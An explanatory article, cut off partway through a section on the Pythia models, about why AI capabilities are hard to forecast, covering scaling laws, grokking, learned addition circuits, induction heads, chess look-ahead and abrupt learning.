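# Predicting the Capabilities of AI Systems That Learn Their Own Algorithms and Architectures

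## What designers specify and what training finds

Most current AI systems, including the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents, are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Its designers choose the function's form, the data it learns from and how to score it. An automatic process called training then adjusts the weights until the scores are good. Training, rather than the designers, produces the procedure the network uses to translate a sentence or find a bug in a program. An explainer by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the abilities of a new model as "discovered, not designed".

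A developer has to commit to an expensive training run, and to the precautions around it, before anyone can test the resulting system. Researchers therefore try to forecast the system's capabilities, meaning the kinds of task it can do reliably under stated test conditions, from the training recipe and the behaviour of existing models. They can forecast the average error in predicting text very accurately. Capabilities are much harder to forecast, in good part because people choose only part of the system and training finds the rest.

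### The recipe

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists the ingredients that people choose: an architecture, a dataset, an objective that measures performance, and a learning rule with its starting conditions. The word "architecture" has two senses. It can mean the blueprint that designers write down, such as the number and type of layers. It can also mean the learned organisation, which is the division of labour that arises among the network's parts during training and does not appear in any specification.

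The usual learning rule is gradient descent. In its simplest form it is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

where θ stands for all the weights together, t counts the steps, L is the error on the training examples and η, the learning rate, sets the size of each step. The gradient ∇L lists, for every weight, how much the error would rise if that weight rose slightly. So the training program runs the network on a batch of examples, measures the error, computes the gradient, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. The weights start out random. A number called the seed fixes the random draw, and two runs that differ only in their seed can end with different learned algorithms, even if their errors are nearly equal.

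Nearly all large language models use an architecture called the transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these lists. Within each layer, attention heads carry information from one place in the text to another. For the current token, a head scores each earlier token, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and brings in information from the earlier tokens in those proportions. A second part of the layer then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

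The blueprint gives every head the same machinery for drawing on earlier text, but which earlier tokens a head selects depends on its weights, which training sets. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the number of weights in a standard transformer, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary, as about 12 × layers × width², where width is the length of the list of numbers representing each token. If designers choose 48 layers and a width of 1,600, training sets the values of roughly 1.5 billion weights.

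### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Language models get most of their training from predicting text, in a stage called pretraining. The network reads a passage from a very large collection of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The program then compares those probabilities with the token that follows. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains the usual error measure as average surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true token, averaged over the text. A probability of one half gives a surprisal of 0.69 nats (natural-logarithm units), and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The average is the pretraining loss, and lower is better. Some authors report the same quantity as log-perplexity, since perplexity is e (the base of natural logarithms) raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity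 of 10 means that the network is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Reinforcement learning comes second. The model attempts tasks, a program or a person or another model scores the attempts, and training changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants, and notes that pretraining loss does not depend on it. People choose the tasks and the scoring, but again not the method the model learns for succeeding at them.

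### Why designers leave so much to training

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) found much the same history in computer chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Experts built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, which helped for a while. Then general methods that used search or learning and far more computation overtook those programs. Sutton concluded that designers should build in only "meta-methods" that can find the complexity of the world, and leave out the findings themselves. His argument is about performance, but it also affects forecasting, because a designer who takes the advice gives up knowing in advance what the finished system will contain.

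A year later OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2. Its designers had trained it only to predict text, yet it could learn a new task from a few examples in its input. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that nobody had built this ability in and that more abilities would follow. The strong form of the hypothesis is that once people have an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. According to Gwern, OpenAI was betting on this hypothesis, while DeepMind expected to invent the necessary pieces one at a time.

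Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the field's many techniques mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

### What a forecast can be about

Someone planning a language model might want to forecast its loss, a capability, or the algorithm behind that capability. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of which contains no arithmetic, so an accurate forecast of it doesn't establish whether the model will get 95% of three-digit additions right without a calculator, or which algorithm it will use. Even a correct forecast of that capability leaves the algorithm unknown. A network could add column by column and carry, store the answers to a large number of sums, or use a method that isn't taught in school. In some small networks, the move from stored answers to a general rule comes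 late and fast, an effect known as grokking. A test on common sums may fail to distinguish networks that use different methods, although they would behave quite differently on longer numbers.

Forecasters can also predict capabilities from outside or from inside a network. A prediction from outside uses the training recipe and the behaviour of models, such as the losses and test scores of smaller models with the same blueprint. A prediction from inside uses a network's weights or its internal activity, as does mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its parts. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight and every gradient, and they attribute the difficulty to complexity. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that several plausible explanations may fit the same behaviour. Good predictions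 from outside are also useful because the large model has no trained weights to examine before its training run starts.

### The scaling law for loss

The main success of prediction from outside is the scaling law, a fitted formula that relates loss to the size of a network, the amount of data or the computing power. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights and found that the loss falls as a power law, so doubling the number of weights multiplies the loss by about 0.95 when data and computing power are not the bottleneck. The details of the architecture mattered surprisingly little. At a similar total size, a network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers.

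Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and proposed the form that has become standard:

L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The constant e (no longer the base of logarithms) is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The term a/N^α is the loss added because the network is finite, and b/D^β is the loss added because its training text is finite. The constants a and b set how large these added losses are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. All five constants come from fitting the formula to the measured losses of existing models.

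For ten times the computing power, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a network 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by a little over three times. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the earlier study's use of one fixed schedule for lowering the learning rate, which made short training runs look worse than they needed to. The earlier models had also been much smaller. To test their own law, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same computing budget as DeepMind's existing Gopher, with 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests. Its ratio of 20 tokens per weight became a rule of thumb, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio is best only for minimising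 loss on a fixed training budget. Developers often train small models for much longer because small models cost less to run.

The original constants had a flaw. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart, refitted the formula and got noticeably different values. Hoffmann's group confirmed the reason, which was that their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected values are e = 1.8172, a = 482.01, α = 0.3478, b = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. Putting three models into the formula gives:

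| Model | N | D | a/N^α | b/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.53 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |

The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so Chinchilla took 4,900 times as much as the small model. The formula predicts that this increase lowers loss from 2.53 to 1.97, which is equivalent to lowering perplexity from about 12.5 to 7.2. This prediction is an extrapolation, since the largest models in the fitted data had about 16 billion weights. The Gopher row shows that the older recipe used too little text. Gopher's network was so large that its limited size added little to its loss, and most of its avoidable loss came from the shortage of text.

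*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) tests such forecasts on 245 of the Hoffmann runs. A power law fitted to the models with at most 4 billion weights missed the losses of the 24 larger ones by 1.34% on average, and a more flexible curve missed by 0.79%. The floor e matters a good deal. On another family of models, a power law without a floor predicted a loss half a nat too low for a 12-billion-weight model. *Predict before you train* (2026) describes a stricter test in particle physics, in which researchers settled on the formula before training five models. The largest error was 0.66%.

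However, a survey cited in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that scaling-law estimates are hard to reproduce and that those built from small models are unreliable. Simon and colleagues write that no framework can robustly predict the scaling exponents from the data and the blueprint in realistic settings, so a new recipe needs a new fit. Extending a trend through calendar time is even riskier, because recipes change. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined figures for 13 OpenAI models and found that since early 2026 the loss has been falling about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025, so extending the earlier trend would have greatly underestimated the decline.

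### A forecast that names no capability

Even a correct forecast of the loss leaves a model's abilities uncertain. The formula has no term for arithmetic, translation or programming, and it covers only pretraining, not what reinforcement learning adds later. For example, the predicted losses of Chinchilla and Gopher differ by less than 0.03, about 1.3%, which is the size of the average error in the tests where the law fit better. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, over seven points more than Gopher.

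Part of the explanation is that loss is an average, and a given skill may affect very few tokens. Gwern's example is a sentence about a woman named Janelle, where the next word must be "she" or "he". Always getting such pronouns right, rather than guessing at random, would lower a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, though any reader would notice the mistakes at once. Rarer skills, such as keeping track of whether a character in a story is still alive, would change the average even less. A small fall in loss could therefore come from one new ability of great practical importance or from slight improvements in a thousand old ones. Researchers have reported many emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, while loss fell smoothly.

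Gwern had the same problem in a 2020 essay. Gwern used the published scaling curve for GPT-3 to project that a thousand times more computation would lower the loss from about 1.73 to 1.24 (on different data from the table above, so the figures are not comparable). In the essay's question-and-answer passage, Gwern answered "I don't know" to the question of what abilities that drop would bring, and knew of nobody else who did. When OpenAI published its losses in November 2026, the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Yudkowsky was commenting on a chart and had not surveyed past forecasts, but Gwern had made the same complaint six years earlier.

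## Algorithms that researchers have found inside trained networks

Researchers have recovered, at least in outline, the procedures that trained networks learned for a handful of tasks. They look for a circuit, a set of connected parts that carries out one identifiable computation, and then damage or replace it to check that the network depends on it. They have done this most completely for small transformers that add numbers.

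### Addition modulo 113

Addition modulo 113 works like addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. Counting past 112 returns to 0, so 50 + 80 gives 130 − 113 = 17.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in tables of operations like this one, mostly modulo 97. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the networks had no access to the digits or the order of the numbers. In one run, a network trained on half of a division table. It got nearly all the training questions right within 1,000 steps, but almost none of the other half until about step 100,000. Its accuracy on that half then rose to nearly perfect after about a million steps. Power and colleagues named this effect grokking.

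Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a transformer trained on modular addition learns to add using trigonometry. They trained their main model, a one-layer transformer, on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. It had memorised those sums by about step 1,400, and its accuracy on the rest jumped at around step 10,000.

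It starts by giving each number a place on several circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network represents that place by the cosine and sine of the angle. The main model relied on five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The middle of the network then adds the angles of the two inputs by means of the school identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

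sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights give every candidate answer c a score on each circle:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score is 1, the highest value a cosine can have, when c is the correct answer. The network adds up the scores from all the circles and outputs the candidate with the highest total.

Take 50 + 80 at k = 14. Each step from one number to the next turns 14 × 360/113 ≈ 44.6 degrees around the circle. The number 50 lands at 70.1 degrees, with cosine 0.3406 and sine 0.9402, and 80 lands at 328.1 degrees, with cosine 0.8494 and sine −0.5278. The identities give

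cosine of the sum: 0.3406 × 0.8494 − 0.9402 × (−0.5278) = 0.7855

sine of the sum: 0.9402 × 0.8494 + 0.3406 × (−0.5278) = 0.6188

These are the coordinates of the point at 38.2 degrees, which is where 17 sits on this circle. The score for 17 is therefore 0.7855² + 0.6188² = 1. However, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 44.6 degrees almost complete a full turn. One circle can hardly tell the two apart, which is why the network needs several:

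| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

The table weights the circles equally, whereas the trained network weights some a little more than others.

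This description has better evidence than most claims about the inside of a neural network. Nanda and colleagues tested it by ablation, which means deleting part of a network's computation and measuring how the loss changes. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss considerably. Deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. Removing the ten signals (a cosine and a sine for each frequency) that the output weights read from the middle of the network raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27 nats, which is worse than guessing evenly among 113 answers (4.73 nats). They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle layer with short trigonometric formulas, and accuracy did not change.

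The same understanding let them follow the circuit as it formed gradually between about steps 1,400 and 9,400, while accuracy on unseen sums stayed low. Accuracy jumped afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers. Weight decay drove this change. It is a common addition to the training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which penalises solutions that need large weights. Without weight decay or something similar, their networks did not grok. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, describes a theory in which a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete under weight decay. Experiments later confirmed the theory's two predictions, that a network that has grokked can go back to memorising if training continues on too little data, and that a network trained on an intermediate amount of data can get stuck at partial success.

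### How much of the algorithm could anyone have predicted?

Nanda and colleagues identified the algorithm by studying networks that had already been trained. Whether someone could have predicted it before training depends on how detailed the prediction has to be.

The frequencies a network uses vary with the random seed. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks in the same way. All four learned the trigonometric method, but one used frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31 and another used 40, 44 and 53. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this happens in a simpler two-layer network. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies, and one comes to dominate during training. He and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that this is the frequency that starts out strongest and whose input and output waves are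 best aligned. Someone could therefore work out a neuron's frequency before training, but would need the random starting weights as well as the architecture, the data and the training rule.

The number of frequencies is easier to predict. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, considered a network that adds modulo n with m randomly drawn frequencies. They proved that the correct answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

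m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Four frequencies are enough for n = 113, even odds (ρ = 0.5) and a lead of a tenth of the maximum score (δ = 0.1). The networks of Nanda and colleagues had between three and five. The agreement is partly luck, since a lead of half the maximum would require twelve. The prediction that the number grows with the logarithm of n is more reliable, and experiments over a wide range of n confirmed it. However, networks with a single hidden layer and fixed input codes learn about n/2 frequencies. The number falls to a handful if designers add a layer or train the input codes. McCracken and colleagues discovered this change but don't know why it happens.

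The method a network learns may also vary. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two versions of a transformer on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which draws equally on both inputs whatever they are. The version with ordinary attention appeared to use the angle-adding method, which they call the clock. The version with constant attention seemed to use a different method, which they call the pizza.

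An ordinary clock face shows how the pizza works. The pairs 10 and 2, 11 and 1, and 8 and 4 all add up to 12, and the midpoints of all three pairs lie on the line that runs from 12 to 6. Every possible sum has its own line through the centre. A network can therefore average the two points, which needs no multiplication, and work out which line the midpoint is closest to. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 3 and 9 or 2 and 8, because all their midpoints fall at the centre. In the formula for the scores, this weakness appears as an extra factor that depends on the difference between the inputs:

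clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its outputs and the clock formula explained 75%. Combining several circles compensated for the network's weakness with opposite numbers, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

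Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention continuously. Networks learned the pizza algorithm below a certain strength and the clock algorithm above it, and some in between appeared to be hybrids. In wider networks the switch happened at a higher strength. Every network in this comparison answered every test question correctly, so test scores could not be used to identify which algorithm a network had learned. The two algorithms together cover only a minority of cases, since only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clean circles. Some of the others arranged them in lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms behind these for later study.

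In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. They examined hundreds of new networks, along with one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong's group had already published. In the middle layer of both types, they found the same flat disc of averaged points, which is the pizza's arrangement. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

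McCracken and colleagues describe both in the same way, using the Chinese remainder theorem. Several numbers below 91 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, and several leave remainder 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. The circles narrow down the answer similarly, though only approximately. In the sum above, the circle at k = 14 leaves 17 and 25 almost tied, and the circle at k = 35 rules out 25.

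The disagreement is partly about what counts as two algorithms rather than two ways of carrying out the same one. Zhong and colleagues rely mainly on how the outputs vary, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues on how the numbers in the middle of the network are arranged. A good fit to one formula is weak evidence against the other. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the clock formula explains 81% of the variation in artificial outputs made with the pizza formula, and vice versa. The networks trained for that paper learned addition modulo 31 under several different learning rules, and all were clocks according to a measure that Zhong's group had devised. A forecaster who had seen a few trained networks could reasonably expect circles in the next one of similar design, but would still be uncertain about the frequencies and the exact way of combining them.

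### Induction heads

Language models contain a circuit that lets them continue a pattern they have seen only once. Suppose a story mentions a Dr Velmora, a name absent from the training data, and the model splits the name into the tokens "Vel" and "mora". When "Vel" comes up again, the model should predict "mora". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes how a pair of attention heads in different layers does this.

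At every position, the head in the earlier layer copies information from the previous token. The list of numbers at "mora" then records both the token itself and the fact that "Vel" came just before it. The head in the later layer is the induction head. When the model reaches the second "Vel", this head searches for an earlier position whose recorded predecessor matches the current token. The position of "mora" matches, so the head raises the probability that "mora" comes next. The same steps run again at the following token, so a model can repeat a whole passage. This version of the circuit needs at least two layers because the second head uses the first head's output.

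The circuit works on names and symbols that were not in the model's training data, because it depends on matching and copying rather than on stored facts. Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads account for much of in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a task from their input. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a direct test on artificial sequences. Models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance when all their induction heads were switched off. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse than before but still beat chance, so it probably had another way of using the context. Switching off the same number of other heads, chosen at random, did little harm.

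Induction heads arise in language models of many sizes, usually within a short stretch of training, so they are better candidates for prediction than the frequencies that a small network uses to add numbers. The architecture includes attention heads that can copy and compare, and ordinary text is full of repeated names and phrases.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess programs traditionally look ahead using code, written by people, that tries out moves and replies. Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, does this too, but also has a neural network that suggests a move from a single look at the board. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether this network had learned to look ahead or only to recognise moves that tend to be good.

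The network is a transformer that treats each square of the board as a token, so the team could see where it stored information. They altered the internal activity on one square at a time and measured the effect on the suggested move. Altering the squares where later moves of the best line would land had an unusually large effect. They also found attention heads that carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. In positions where the network found a single best line, a simple classifier could use the network's internal activity to predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line of play, though this varies a great deal with the position.

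Jenner and colleagues tested the network on puzzles they picked because simple rules of thumb were unlikely to solve them. The results show that the network can look ahead, but not how often it does so in ordinary games. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that the network's learned preferences among moves can override the result of its look-ahead, so that it misses a puzzle even though the look-ahead works. A forecaster who knew that the network contained this algorithm could therefore still be wrong about its next move.

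### How language models add

Researchers have proposed rival explanations of how large language models do ordinary addition, which should be an easy case because the task is familiar and schools teach a method for it.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something close to the clock in three medium-sized language models. The models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a straight line for their size with circles for their repeating digits. For example, 7, 17 and 27 share a position on a circle with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by combining the positions of the two inputs into the position of the sum, much as the small networks do.

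Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion. They looked at individual neurons and found what they call a bag of heuristics. Each important neuron responds to one simple pattern, such as an answer in a certain range or with certain last digits, and raises the probability of answers that fit it. One neuron, for instance, promotes answers between 4 and 6, such as "5" and "005". Enough of these neurons together usually make the right answer the most likely, although no single neuron solves the sum.

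*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by Anthropic. The model adds 36 and 59 using parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the answer, while another uses something like a memorised table to find the last digit, where inputs ending in 6 and 9 make an answer ending in 5 more likely. Together, these results give 95. When the model was asked how it had done the sum, its reply described the textbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, so users can't rely on asking the model to find out which algorithm it used.

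These findings conflict less than the titles suggest. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 could be responding to a position on a circle with period 10, and Claude's table of last digits contains the same information as that circle. The step from the inputs to the sum is still in dispute. If a model carries out one general rotation, it should be about equally reliable for all numbers in its range, whereas a model with a collection of separate rules should fail on clusters of sums that its rules don't cover. The two accounts therefore imply different forecasts for sums nobody has tested yet.

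More recent work on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, favours a shared mechanism. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that the model uses one set of circles, with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, for many kinds of addition. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) sets out the steps for days, months and hours. To find the month two months after November, the model turns November into 11, adds 2 to get 13, subtracts 12 to get 1, and turns 1 into January. This is modular addition, the same kind of task as in the small networks. Llama does it by reusing machinery for decimal numbers, presumably because its training text contains so many of them. Extrapolating from the small networks would have wrongly predicted a circle with twelve places for the months.

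The training data shape this machinery in a partly predictable way. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained networks on six-digit sums written in different number bases. Researchers could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 from the base-10 network, and by 3, 5 and 15 from the base-15 network. The base-16 network had no such clean structure. The proposed reason is again the Chinese remainder theorem, since 10 (2 × 5) and 15 (3 × 5) each split into smaller factors that share no divisor above 1, but 16 does not.

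The learned organisation also differs between models. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that in models that are good at arithmetic, attention heads move information between positions and the other part of each layer gathers it. Models that struggle with arithmetic lack this division of labour, even though all transformers have both parts.

### Is training a search for programs?

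Some researchers generalize from cases like these to the program synthesis hypothesis, which holds that deep learning succeeds because training in effect searches for simple programs that explain the data. A program here means a solution made of small steps that each use only a few inputs. Every network's architecture already fits that definition in a trivial sense, so the hypothesis is that the learned weights build a second, more specific program out of the general architecture the designers supplied.

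The model for this idea is Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction from the 1960s. An ideal predictor would consider every program that reproduces the data so far and give each a weight of 2^(−length), with length measured in bits. A program ten bits shorter than another therefore gets 1,024 times the weight. No computer can carry this out exactly. Gradient descent works differently, but the hypothesis is that it tends to find similar solutions.

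Apart from the circuits themselves, the main argument that networks learn algorithms is that learning would be very hard without such structure. A 1989 theorem shows that any continuous method of approximating smooth functions needs on the order of ε^(−d/r) parameters to reach an error ε on an arbitrary function of d inputs with smoothness r. With 1,000 inputs, a smoothness of 2 and an error of 0.1, that is 10^500 parameters. Real networks learn from images with a million pixels using only millions or billions of weights, so the functions they learn must be very special. Functions that break down into small steps are a natural candidate, because a network of moderate size can carry out any computation that a moderately sized circuit of logic gates can. Some direct support comes from the image classifier InceptionV1, in which researchers traced a car detector back to detectors for windows,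 wheels and car bodies, and traced those back to simpler shapes.

Grokking is also consistent with the hypothesis. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied already scored nearly perfectly on its training sums when it began to build the trigonometric circuit, so something other than a better fit to the training data must have favoured the circuit. That may be weight decay, which plausibly favours compact solutions in a rough way.

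However, researchers get their clearest results in tiny networks trained with strong weight decay on tasks that mathematicians understood long ago, where they have the best chance of understanding the answer. Even on such a task, most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained did not have clean circles. Defenders of the hypothesis reply that structure may be present but hard to read. They cite a study in which neuroscientists' standard methods failed to explain a simple microprocessor, although the chip was certainly running programs. This is a fair reply to the claim that messy networks refute the hypothesis, but it also means that messy networks can't count in its favour. If the hypothesis is compatible with both clean and messy networks, the clean ones are weaker evidence for it than they seem.

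Power and colleagues also reported a result that fits the hypothesis poorly. Even with 95% of the table as training data, their networks only memorised x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 and never learned the formula within the time allowed. The formula makes a very short program, yet the networks did learn a rule that looks more complicated to a person, which was to divide x by y if y is odd and to subtract y from x otherwise. The hypothesis could still hold, because the networks saw arbitrary symbols and had a limited number of steps, so the formula may not have been short or easy to find in their terms. If so, simplicity as a person would judge it is a poor guide to what training will find.

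Another objection is that many algorithms fit the same inputs and outputs. A table of stored answers and the trigonometric method agree on every training example, and the clock and the pizza agree on every possible example. Solomonoff's answer is to prefer the shortest program, but a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In a neural network, the blueprint and the learning rule have the role of the language. Strong attention makes multiplication easy and so favours the clock, whereas constant attention favours the pizza. To predict an algorithm from the hypothesis, a forecaster would need to know what counts as simple for a particular blueprint and learning rule. Zhong and colleagues learned this for modular addition by training networks and examining the algorithms inside them.

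## Why an ability can form suddenly while overall loss falls smoothly

The transformer that learned addition modulo 113 had memorised its training sums long before it could answer new ones, so its late improvement did not come from a fall in training loss. Networks can also learn suddenly when every training example is new, which leaves them nothing to memorise. Their loss stays level for a long time and then drops quickly. Researchers call this abrupt learning and have found it in both small networks trained on puzzles and language models. Yet a language model's total loss falls smoothly enough to predict with a scaling law.

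### Sparse parity

The standard example of abrupt learning is sparse parity. The input is n random signs, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the signs at k fixed positions. The network trains on inputs paired with their answers and has to learn which positions matter.

Suppose positions 4, 19 and 33 out of 50 matter. A learner that has found 4 and 19, and answers with their product, is right only when the sign at position 33 is +1, which is half the time, so it does no better than a learner that has found nothing. There are 19,600 ways to choose three positions out of 50, and every choice scores 50% except the correct one, which scores 100%. In principle, a few dozen examples contain enough information to identify the correct choice. The difficulty is computational, because a partly correct choice scores no better than a completely wrong one, so the learner can't improve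 one position at a time.

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained fifteen kinds of network on rows of 10, 20 or 30 signs, of which two, three or four determined the correct answer. With a suitable learning rate, every kind solved every version of the task within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. For almost all of them, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell rapidly.

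Such a network does not seem to learn by random search. A random search is most likely to succeed at the very start, but Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million runs. Runs with the same starting weights also learned at about the same time, even when they trained on different examples. The examples should have mattered more if the network were searching at random.

From the first step, the gradient raises the weights on the correct positions relative to the others. Suppose the input is five signs, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the first two. A single neuron adds up all five signs, with every weight starting at 1, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The neuron's score is its output times the correct answer, averaged over the 32 possible inputs. Raising the weight on either of the first two signs improves this score at a rate of 3/16,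 and raising any of the other three weights worsens it at a rate of 1/16. A single neuron of this kind can't compute a parity, so separating the two groups of weights is only the beginning of a solution. With longer inputs the difference between the groups shrinks, and training needs many more examples to distinguish it from chance.

The separation also speeds up. Barak and colleagues analysed an idealised network that multiplies k sums together, each taken over its own part of the input. The weight on each correct position grows at a rate equal to the product of the other correct weights. If there are three correct positions and their weights all start at 1, each weight w grows at the rate w². It takes half a unit of time to go from 1 to 2, a quarter to go from 2 to 4, and an eighth to go from 4 to 8. Until the correct weights are large, the irrelevant signs outweigh them and the answers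 look random. For long inputs, such a network provably spends nearly all of its training time with an error of at least 49%.

So the network makes steady progress that doesn't show in its loss or accuracy. Barak and colleagues tracked this progress in ordinary networks by measuring the largest change in any weight since the start of training, which rose throughout the plateau. Two of the fifteen kinds of network had no plateau, and their error fell steadily from the start, so whether learning looks sudden depends on the architecture as well as the task.

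Sparse parity is an extreme case, since most real tasks reward partial solutions. Barak and colleagues left open to what extent language contains similar subproblems. More recent work suggests that learning which parts of a text to attend to is one of them.

### Attention patterns in the Pythia models

Pythia is a family of open language models whose developers saved 154 copies of each network, called checkpoints, over 143,000 training steps. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia models of five sizes, with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, using ten training runs of each size, each with a different random seed.

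The main task was to repeat a string. The model reads a string that ends in 9, followed by the same string without the 9, and passes if it gives 9 the highest probability of any token. All ten models with 160 million weights learned this, and so did all ten with 410 million. At smaller sizes, models trained from some random seeds never learned it, and the others learned it at widely different times. Larger models learned it earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped from one checkpoint to the next, so pass-or-fail scoring did not cause the jump.

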